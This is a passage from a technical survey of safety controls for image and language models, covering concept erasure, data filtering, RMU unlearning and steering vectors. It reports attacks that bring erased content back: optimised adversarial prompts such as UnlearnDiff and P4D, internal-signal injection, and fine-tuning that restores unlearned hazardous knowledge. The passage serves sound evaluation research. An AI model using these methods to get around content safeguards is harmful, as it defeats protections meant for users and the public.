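| SPM | 34% | 54% | 62% |

Every method made the model fail on at least a third of the prompts that the erasure should not have affected. The losses were largest for concepts closest to the target. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, none of the six models could generate a blue chair.

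The last column measures attribute leakage, where an attribute appears on the wrong object. Saha and colleagues erased an object, such as a bench, and then asked for it together with another, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The original model already put the attribute on the wrong object in 36% of cases, and erasure added between 17 and 26 percentage points. In one example, the bench disappeared but the bird became wooden, which a check for only benches and birds would count as a complete success. Attention maps showed that the word "wooden", which used to act on the bench, now acted on the bird.

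Much of this damage is avoidable. On this test, RECE both erased more and preserved more than MACE, AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM. UCE preserved more than RECE but erased less, so choosing between those two involves a tradeoff. Other settings could change these rankings.

The size of the losses also depends heavily on the test. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) erased one CIFAR-10 class at a time, such as cats or aeroplanes, and asked for "a photo of" each of the other nine. Accuracy on those nine was 98.5% with UCE, close to the original model's 98.7%, and 85.6% with ESD. Prompts with several attributes probably expose damage that these simple ones miss, but that may not explain the whole difference from Saha and colleagues' results. Their figures are better evidence about demanding prompts than about everyday use.

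### Measuring the neighbours

Quality scores on ordinary captions can almost entirely miss damage to related concepts. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Text Prompts* that most COCO captions have little to do with the erased concept. They propose a metric, Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation, which measures how often the model can still draw things that resemble the target in shape or context. For example, they ask for cameras and phones after erasing "gun", and for goldfish after erasing "tench", a freshwater fish.

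Their own method, TICoE, uses an ESD-style loss with two additions. A language model writes many descriptions of the concept, and each training step uses a random blend of their embeddings, so that erasure doesn't depend on one wording. The method also trains on pictures of the concept at several scales, which is meant to help it distinguish a gun from other objects of similar shape. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that also combines text and pictures. In the table, attack success is the share of optimised prompts that still produced a gun, and FID refers to ordinary captions after the erasure of "gun":

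| Method | Attack success | FID | Cameras | Phones | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| ESD | 20% | 31.8 | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| UCE | 36% | 35.6 | 87% | 94% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 35.9 | 40% | 53% | 48% |
| TICoE | 2% | 30.9 | 92% | 96% | 96% |

UCE and Co-Erasing have almost the same FID, but when prompted for a camera, a model edited with UCE still draws one 87% of the time, compared with only 40% for Co-Erasing. ESD has a better FID than UCE but draws cameras less reliably. Comparing these methods by FID alone would therefore miss the damage that differs most between them.

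TICoE was best at both erasing guns and preserving related objects. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 50 or 60 images per concept, so small differences between the methods mean little, but a gap of 50 points is too large to be due to chance. It is less clear which part of TICoE protects the related objects. In their main ablation, Li and colleagues remove the blended descriptions and the multi-scale pictures in turn, but they report FID and CLIP score instead of the new metric.

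### Rotating the weights

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the kind of edit UCE makes, which adds a correction to *W* and so changes its columns' directions, their lengths and the angles between them together. In a small experiment, halving all the weights in the key and value matrices barely affected pictures of a cat. Rotating all the columns together changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They conclude that a concept depends mostly on the columns' directions, while general quality depends on the angles between them.

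Their method, orthogonal concept erasure, therefore only rotates (or reflects) the whole matrix. It replaces *W*₀ with *PW*₀ and, for a single concept, minimises

$$\lVert P W_0 C_1 - W_0 C_* \rVert^2 + \lVert P W_0 C_0 - W_0 C_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\top}P = I$$

The columns of *C*₁, *C*\* and *C*₀ are the embeddings of the erased, replacement and protected concepts. The constraint preserves lengths and angles, and a standard matrix decomposition gives the best *P* without training. With many concepts, matching each one to its own replacement creates conflicts, so the method instead acts on the subspace that the erased concepts span together. The protected set includes word embeddings from 30,000 COCO captions.

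Sun and colleagues erased 10, 50 or 100 celebrities at once and used a face recogniser to check both them and 100 other celebrities. FID compares pictures for ordinary captions with the original model's:

| Method | 10 erased: recognised | 10 erased: others recognised | 100 erased: recognised | 100 erased: others recognised | 100 erased: FID | 100 erased: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 98% | 99% | 98% | – | – |
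| ESD | 10% | 35% | 19% | 24% | 17.2 | 1,800 s |
| UCE | 2% | 91% | 59% | 77% | 28.1 | 2.1 s |
| RECE | 0% | 80% | 0% | 22% | 140.1 | 25 s |
| MACE | 2% | 97% | 8% | 92% | 20.9 | 1,800 s |
| SPEED | 3% | 97% | 5% | 93% | 18.4 | 5.0 s |
| Orthogonal erasure | 1% | 97% | 3% | 94% | 18.3 | 4.3 s |

UCE works well for 10 celebrities, but for 100 it leaves most targets recognisable and damages almost a quarter of the others. RECE's perfect score on the 100 targets is misleading, since an FID of 140 suggests the model has lost much of its ability to draw anything. ESD again shows that FID isn't enough, since it has the lowest FID in the table but the recogniser identified only 24% of the celebrities that ESD should have preserved.

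Orthogonal erasure removed 100 celebrities and lost only three percentage points on the others, which is strong evidence that large-scale erasure needn't harm close neighbours much. Its advantage over SPEED, another closed-form method, is small. With 500 images per group, a difference of two points could be chance, although orthogonal erasure was also slightly ahead on both measures with 10 and 50 celebrities. Rotation isn't the only way to protect neighbours, because SPEED, which like UCE adds a correction to the weights, protects them nearly as well.

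### Stopping once the concept has moved far enough

ESD and UCE aim for a fixed target, even if a smaller change would already hide the concept. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, set limits instead. Let *e* be the embedding of the erased concept and *g* that of a general one, such as "person" for Barack Obama. Their two main losses are

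$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\cos(We, W_0e) - m_{\text{push}},\, 0\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(We, W_0g)}{\cos(W_0e, W_0g)},\, 0\right)$$

The push loss moves the concept away from its old meaning until the similarity between them falls to *m*_push. The pull loss acts only if the concept's similarity to the general concept drops below a set fraction of its original value, which is 40% when *m*_pull = 0.4. Two further losses keep the general concept and the model's unprompted predictions from changing.

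The safety knob is *m*_push, with lower values erasing more. Chatthee and colleagues varied it, along with the strength of rival methods that have such a setting, and compared trade-off curves instead of single points. For celebrities and artistic styles, they measured preservation on people and styles the method had not seen in training. Push-pull anchoring had the best trade-off for celebrities, styles, and characters and products. For nudity, it was about level with a method called DUO. One limitation is that rivals that normally use a protected list received only the general concepts, so UCE might do better with its own list.

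### The price of resisting attacks

A more thorough erasure should withstand prompts that someone has optimised to bring the concept back. Chatthee and colleagues tested this for nudity with two automated attacks, UnlearnDiff and CCE. They measured preservation on ordinary captions with CMMD, which compares sets of pictures as FID does and for which lower is also better:

| Method | UnlearnDiff success | CCE success | CMMD |
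|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
| Push-pull anchoring | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |

STEREO, which searches for such prompts during training and erases them too, was the most robust method overall but preserved ordinary pictures by far the least. Push-pull anchoring preserved them the most, but the UnlearnDiff attack still succeeded against it 83% of the time. DUO only partly fits this trade-off between robustness and preservation, because it resisted both attacks better than ESD and also preserved ordinary pictures better.

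Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with MMA-Diffusion, a fixed collection of adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn reduced the attack success rate to 0% with an FID of 57, while UCE had an FID of 39 but a success rate of 38%. However, when they repeated their own edit on adversarial embeddings, as RECE does, the success rate fell from 12% to 1% and FID rose only from 38.3 to 39.7, so robustness doesn't always reduce image quality much. A fixed collection is probably an easier test than UnlearnDiff, which searches for new prompts against each edited model.

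The loss of quality also depends on how broad the concept is. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that erasure methods work less well on broad concepts such as violence than on a single character, because violence can mean bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot. In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from suppressing such a broad concept in Z-Image, a recent flow model. They used GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts. The original model scored 61.2.

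An ESD-style method that erased only sexual content lowered the GenEval score to 54.1. When it erased seven categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, the unsafe rate fell from 12.2% to 1.3%, but the GenEval score dropped to 14.5. Zheng and colleagues' method left an unsafe rate of 4.1% and a score of 55.2. It trains on partly denoised pictures produced by the edited model, much as OPSA trains a language model on its own answers. For each picture, the edited model learns to respond to an unsafe prompt as the original model would to a safe one. The training also includes harmless "anchor" prompts, on which the edited model learns to match the original, and their share determines how strongly the method protects ordinary pictures.

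Part of that difference arises because the ESD-style method removed more unsafe pictures. For sexual content alone, however, Zheng and colleagues' method had both a lower unsafe rate (1.1% versus 1.8%) and a higher GenEval score (59.1 versus 54.1).

### Suppression or removal

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ESD removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of claim by examining the internal signals of models with erased concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe these signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

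Researchers compared how the original and erased models responded to pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, to find features that responded much less to the concept after erasure. They then added a fixed signal, built from about 30 of these features, to the erased model while it generated new scenes, without changing the weights or prompts. They counted a case as a recovery if a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than with a matched random signal and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

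The audit covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations were suitable for testing. The concept returned in 40 of them:

| Type of concept | Recovered | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 | 28 |
| Artistic styles | 5 | 19 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 | 20 |

Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory. They chose the model's layers in two different ways and counted a case as a success if either worked, and earlier results on the same test scenes had influenced the design. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures of cats with a UCE-edited model, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none for the random signal. This 15-point difference was below the original threshold. On the newer FLUX model, the detector found one dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48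 for the random signal.

The detector can also give a false positive on a fragment of the concept, such as cat fur without a cat. But at least some of the recoveries are real. In a separate sample, three people found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 cat pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the random signal.

The audit's recoveries show that the erased model can still turn the added signal into a picture. They do not establish how much information about cats the erased model retains, because the signal comes from the original model and carries such information itself. The signal can even produce the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it. A failed recovery is equally hard to interpret, since a different signal might have worked. For example, the sparse features rarely restored three painters' styles, but a simpler signal, the average difference between the two kinds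 of prompt, brought back the brushwork.

One would expect this from an edit that changes how the model processes a word but leaves most of its ability to generate images intact. Five of the six methods changed only cross-attention weights, and the concept returned in 35 of their 54 cases. The sixth, ESD-u, changes the other layers, and the concept returned in 5 of its 13 cases. The two groups don't cover exactly the same concepts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

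Suppression may be enough for a service that accepts only prompts, because its users can't access the model's internal signals. People who download the weights can change those signals or retrain the model. Zheng and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks they defend against, because it can in principle restore any erased concept.

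## Filtering training data and unlearning knowledge

The earliest safety knob is leaving harmful material out of the training data. Unlike concept erasure, this leaves little in the weights for anyone to restore. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and developers remove those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from those harmless documents.

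As with safety fine-tuning, every setting needs its own training run, but here each run starts from scratch. Researchers also need to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, to use in place of the base model in comparisons. Most published experiments therefore use models far smaller than commercial ones. Developers still filter their training data. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content before training a current language model.

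### Leaving out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter used a list of terms typical of hazardous biology, such as "pathogen", and removed every document that contained two or more of them. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

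O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing scores 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals for harmful text.

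The effect of filtering largely survived further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as the circuit-broken models could withstand. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share could be higher in the training data if hazardous documents are rarer there than in the test collection. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology after filtering. The web probably repeats most harmless facts often enough for a model to learn them from the remaining documents.

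In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) varied the filtering threshold in a similar experiment at Anthropic. At their chosen setting, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the margin above guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology. The result is weak evidence about stronger models, because even the unfiltered model scored so low that always picking the longest answer would probably have beaten it.

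The experiment also showed that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. A prompted language model was the best of six classifiers at separating artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. But when Chen and colleagues added it to their filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

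### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, which make up 3.7% of the text. The model became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although none of those articles had been removed. A stricter filter that also dropped these three subjects removed more knowledge of biology but made the model even worse at the three subjects. Predictions on culture, geography and history improved slightly, because those subjects made up more of the fixed amount of training. A model's score on a general benchmark can therefore rise while it gets worse at subjects related to the filtered one.

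Some of this damage comes from removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous from ordinary science. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document, then replaced those tokens with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. In a milder version, they left the medical tokens in place as context but did not train the model to predict them.

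To compare the trade-offs, they trained models with 521 million parameters at filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering. After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

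The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, but its scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably. It answered health questions with sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few passages the filters miss.

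### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, which takes far less compute than training a new one. The best-known method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP test. It uses a "forget" collection of hazardous text and a "retain" collection of ordinary text, and trains some of the weights to minimise

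$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the internal signal for a token at one chosen layer, and *h*₀ is the original model's signal for the same token. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction of length one, and *c* sets how far along *u* the signal should go. The forget term replaces the signals for hazardous text with one meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little usable information. The retain term keeps the signals for ordinary text as they were. The weight *α* is the safety knob, and lowering it strengthens suppression.

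The difficulty is that hazardous and harmless text can produce similar signals. In the extreme case, a token from each collection has exactly the same signal *h*₀, so the edit must move both together. The best compromise is then

$$h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\,h_0}{1 + \alpha}$$

Both signals move halfway to the meaningless vector at *α* = 1 and only 1% of the way at *α* = 99. In this case *α* cannot make the edit selective, just as UCE's general penalty could not separate "red car" from "red bus".

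RMU became a standard comparison for later methods, but within months researchers questioned its durability. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Łucki and colleagues restored benchmark scores after RMU by fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### What unlearning costs, and how long it lasts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested nine unlearning methods on three current open models. Some destroyed the model. Gradient ascent, which simply makes the hazardous text less likely, cut Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score to the 25% expected from guessing, but its MMLU score also fell to 28%. RMU was usually among the best. After unlearning, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material:

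| Model | WMDP-Bio: original | After RMU | After fine-tuning | MMLU: original | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 74.3% | 70.0% |

On the first two models, RMU removed much of the hazardous knowledge with almost no loss on MMLU, but fine-tuning that was not designed as an attack restored nearly all of it. In cybersecurity, it restored less, between a third and two-thirds of what RMU had removed. A company that adapted the model for customer service could undo the unlearning without noticing.

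Removal was most thorough on Gemma 4, but it also did the most damage to the model's other knowledge. The average MMLU score understates this damage because the loss falls mainly on subjects related to the removed knowledge. When Jin and colleagues analysed their own method, REX, they found that ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, though they make up only 15% of MMLU's questions. On Gemma 4, REX lowered the overall score by 5.6 points, which implies a drop of more than 20 points in those ten subjects. RMU left the model at about the same level there, 60.4% compared with 59.8% for REX.

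REX is designed to make removal last by moving the knowledge before deleting it. The three models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks ("experts") and a router selects a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to every layer. Developers train only these on hazardous text, and train the original experts on ordinary text to work without them. They then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the rest. On Qwen3.5, this cut the WMDP-Bio score to 32.4%. After fine-tuning, the score was 42.8%, far below the 78.3% for RMU alone.

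But that comparison favours REX. Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back before fine-tuning to absorb any hazardous knowledge, then removed them again afterwards. Only the developer can do this, because the public model doesn't include those experts. The result therefore shows only that REX withstands the developer's own later training, not a user's.

Proud and Fram tested several unlearning methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless targets such as the programming language Perl. They wanted to remove Perl while lowering success rates in Python and Bash by less than 10 points each. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems solved first declined slowly and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop at a chosen suppression strength.

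Editing one layer gave a smoother decline, and all five runs stayed within the limits on damage. But a little retraining restored at least half of the lost skill in every case. In other experiments, models that no longer gave a fact when asked directly could still recognise it when the question took another form. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone cannot currently justify releasing a model's weights.

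Very gentle unlearning settings can lose much of their effect when the model is saved. Developers usually train with precise numbers and then save the weights in a coarser format, so rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In two early experiments, the measured effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. Developers should therefore test the model in the format that users will run.

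### Filtered data and human figures

Evidence on image models is much weaker. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, but the text encoder, the network that interprets prompts, had already been trained on unfiltered data. Schramowski and colleagues compared this version with 1.4, both alone and with their safety guidance. The figures are the share of images flagged as inappropriate, and the first two rows use the Max setting for guidance:

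| Prompts | 1.4 | 1.4 with guidance | 2.0 | 2.0 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 35% | 6% | 29% | 5% |
| I2P, all categories | 39% | 9% | 40% | 10% |
| "Japanese body" and similar | 36% | 9% | 12% | 6% |

Filtering seems to have greatly reduced nudity that the prompt did not ask for, but it had little effect on prompts likely to produce sexual images. Guidance on the unfiltered model worked better than filtering alone in every row. Version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. It also doesn't measure whether the generated people looked worse.

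That complaint became prominent with Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. Users shared generated pictures of people with twisted or missing limbs, and many blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. This was only a suspected cause, because Stable Diffusion 3 also differed from earlier versions in its architecture and text encoders.

The suspicion is plausible because nude pictures show anatomy clearly, and an overcautious filter may also discard pictures of swimmers, athletes and people lying down. The language-model experiments showed this kind of damage to neighbouring subjects. But P4D attack prompts could still make Stable Diffusion 3 produce nudity. To settle the question, researchers would need to train two image models that differ only in the filter and compare how well they draw clothed people.

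### Must a model know what it should avoid?

Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all inappropriate images from training data. Their guidance method uses the model's own predictions for unsafe content, so the model must have learned what such content is. They assumed, but did not test, that a model without this knowledge would be harder to control.

Later work on language models supports the argument for some kinds of content. In 2025, Maini and colleagues (in *Safety Pretraining*) and Li and colleagues separately trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that after safety fine-tuning, these models sometimes resisted attacks less well than models that had seen such text. *Safety Pretraining* therefore supplements filtering by rewriting unsafe web text into safer narratives and adding examples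 of refusals.

Filtering specialised knowledge out of the training data may make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never learned from medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

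Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is enough to recognise medicine as a whole, but filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so an operator could not easily allow one and block the other. It would also fail to identify insults, which use familiar words in a hostile way. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no special facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

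Nudity in pictures falls between the two sides, since a model can learn much of what it needs to draw it from swimwear and medical drawings. If an image model had learned nothing about nudity, safety guidance would have no useful direction to push in, but there would also be little to suppress. The argument matters most after incomplete filtering, when a model can still draw nudes but may represent the concept poorly. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is such a case, yet guidance still reduced flagged images on sexual prompts by 83%, the same proportion as on version 1.4. Its unfiltered text encoder may have helped, because it had learned what the words in the safety prompt meant.

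## Steering vectors and the cost of their strength

Data filtering and unlearning set the suppression strength before anyone uses the model. A steering vector doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can adjust its strength between requests. As the strength rises, the model loses some accuracy and eventually stops writing intelligible text.

### Making and adding a steering vector

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers, and each of the model's 32 layers changes it. The final version determines the probabilities of the next token. A behaviour such as refusing often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these lists.

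To find that direction, developers collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour, such as the same request followed by a refusal and by a compliant answer. At one layer, they record the activation *h*⁺ for the text that shows the behaviour and *h*⁻ for the text that doesn't, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

While the model runs, a program replaces each activation *h* at that layer with

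$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The number *a* is the safety knob. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative value pushes it away, and *a* = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. Suppose there are only two numbers per token, and refusals average (3, 1) while compliant answers average (1, 2). Then *v* is (2, −1), and *a* = 0.5 turns (1, 4) into (2, 3.5).

The same *a* can steer one model strongly and another weakly, because the typical length of an activation differs between models and between layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a share of the typical activation length. The best layers for steering also differ between models. For seven behaviours, they were layers 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

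### An early test on Claude

Developers can also steer with the features of a sparse autoencoder, the tool used in the audit of concept erasure. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly level between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so they could have missed small losses within the range.

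Steering also had side effects within the sweet spot. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9. The researchers had chosen features by the texts that activate them, but those texts did not reliably predict what turning up the features would do. A neutrality feature worked better, reducing bias in nine categories with at most a slight loss of accuracy on the bias test.

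*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found clearer drawbacks to amplifying refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model refused more harmless requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It refused none of the test questions, so refusals did not cause the lower scores.

### A linear benefit and a quadratic cost

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why weak steering might reduce quality only a little. The model's last layer gives each possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Steering with strength *r* shifts the scores by amounts that the researchers assume are proportional to *r*.

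Let *B* be the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, so that *B* runs from −1 to 1. For the benefit, Wolf and colleagues assume linear separability: each unit of *r* raises the score of every acceptable answer, relative to every unacceptable one, by at least some fixed amount 2*D*. The odds of an acceptable answer then grow by a factor of at least exp(2*Dr*). These odds equal (1 + *B*)/(1 − *B*), and half their logarithm is arctanh(*B*), so

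$$B(r) \ge \tanh\left(D r + \operatorname{arctanh}(B_0)\right)$$

where *B*₀ is the value without steering. (The published theorem has the full gap where this formula has half of it, but the proof supports the half.) Unless *B*₀ is very close to −1, this lower bound rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off near 1.

For the cost, they assume that steering has random side effects on unrelated questions. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. Steering happens to raise the score of one wrong answer by *x*, relative to the right one, and to lower the other by *x*. The first gains more than the second loses, so their combined weight grows from 0.2 to 0.1(exp(*x*) + exp(−*x*)), which is at least 0.2(1 + *x*²/2). Since *x* is proportional to *r*, the chance of a correct answer has an upper bound that falls with the square of *r*.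 In simplified form,

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1 + c\,r^2)}$$

where *P*₀ is the accuracy without steering and *c* sets how fast the bound falls. With *B*₀ = −0.5, *D* = 1, *P*₀ = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1, the bounds are:

| Strength *r* | *B*, at least | Unacceptable answers, at most | Accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 29% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 5% | 74% |
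| 4 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 61% |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 lowers the limit on unacceptable answers by 70 percentage points and the limit on accuracy by 6. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the limit on unacceptable answers by another 5 points and the limit on accuracy by another 13. If real models behaved like this, an operator should set the strength to about 2 and use another method for the remaining failures.

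But the second bound is only a ceiling on accuracy. The true accuracy could be far below it even at low strength, so the theorem doesn't prove that weak steering does little harm. The ceiling can also be higher than the original accuracy, in which case it doesn't prove any loss. The full formula multiplies the term (1 + *cr*²) by another factor, which was at most 0.5 in the researchers' results. With a factor of 0.5, the ceiling in this example starts at 89% and drops below the original 80% only when *r* exceeds 3.2.

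The assumption that side effects are random probably fails for questions close to the suppressed topic. A vector that steers a model away from explaining chemical weapons might systematically lower the scores of correct chemistry answers. Accuracy in chemistry would then fall linearly from the start as the vector's strength increases.

### Where the predicted shapes held

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version away from harmful and racist answers, and the safety-trained chat version towards them. In all four cases *B* followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science) was highest near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola. Scores on HumanEval, a set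 of programming problems, followed the same pattern. At a strength of 2.5 the loss was still moderate.

This supports the practical advice more than the theory behind it. The researchers fitted the slope of each curve to the data. For the benefit, the fitted slopes were 0.5 to 3, but estimates made directly from the scores were 0.1 to 0.4. For the loss of quality, the two ranges were closer, at 0.33 to 0.66 fitted and 0.1 to 0.4 estimated directly. Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak, so the shape is weak evidence that the side effects are random.

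The quadratic rule also fails at high strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the increase in a model's prediction error is quadratic only near zero strength and eventually levels off. Once *av* is much larger than *h*, the sum depends almost entirely on *v*, so the model predicts the same next token whatever the prompt.

### When the text breaks

Models become unusable well before that limit. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with mean-difference vectors in its first 16 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests. All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 (20%) were coherent at strength 3 and 4 (1%) at strength 5.

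The strength at which steering ruins the text also depends on the direction, even within the same model. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model between two values, self-direction and security. At strength 4, coherence was 91.0 out of 100 when steering towards one value but 28.5 towards the other. In the second direction, coherence fell from 90.3 at strength 3 to 11.6 at strength 5.

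The usual explanation is that a model's ordinary activations occupy only a small part of the activation space, and strong steering moves them outside it, giving later layers inputs unlike any from training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this, while *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists it as a hypothesis, along with the possibility that the vector contains unrelated features. The explanation is plausible and suggests two remedies, which are choosing a less disruptive change and keeping activations within their normal range.

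### Choosing a less harmful change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the fact that many different changes to an activation move it equally far along the wanted direction. They look for the one that disturbs other features least. Let *h* be the original activation, *d* the wanted direction and *x* the new activation, all scaled to length one. Their method, COAST, solves

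$$\min_x\ (x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1,\quad d^{\top}x = t$$

The target *t* is the safety knob because it sets how closely the new activation must align with *d*. The method minimises collateral damage, the average squared change along other features. The matrix *Σ* determines how heavily a change in each direction is penalised. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it as the average of *hh*ᵀ over activations on reference text, so the penalty is larger along directions that the model uses often or strongly.

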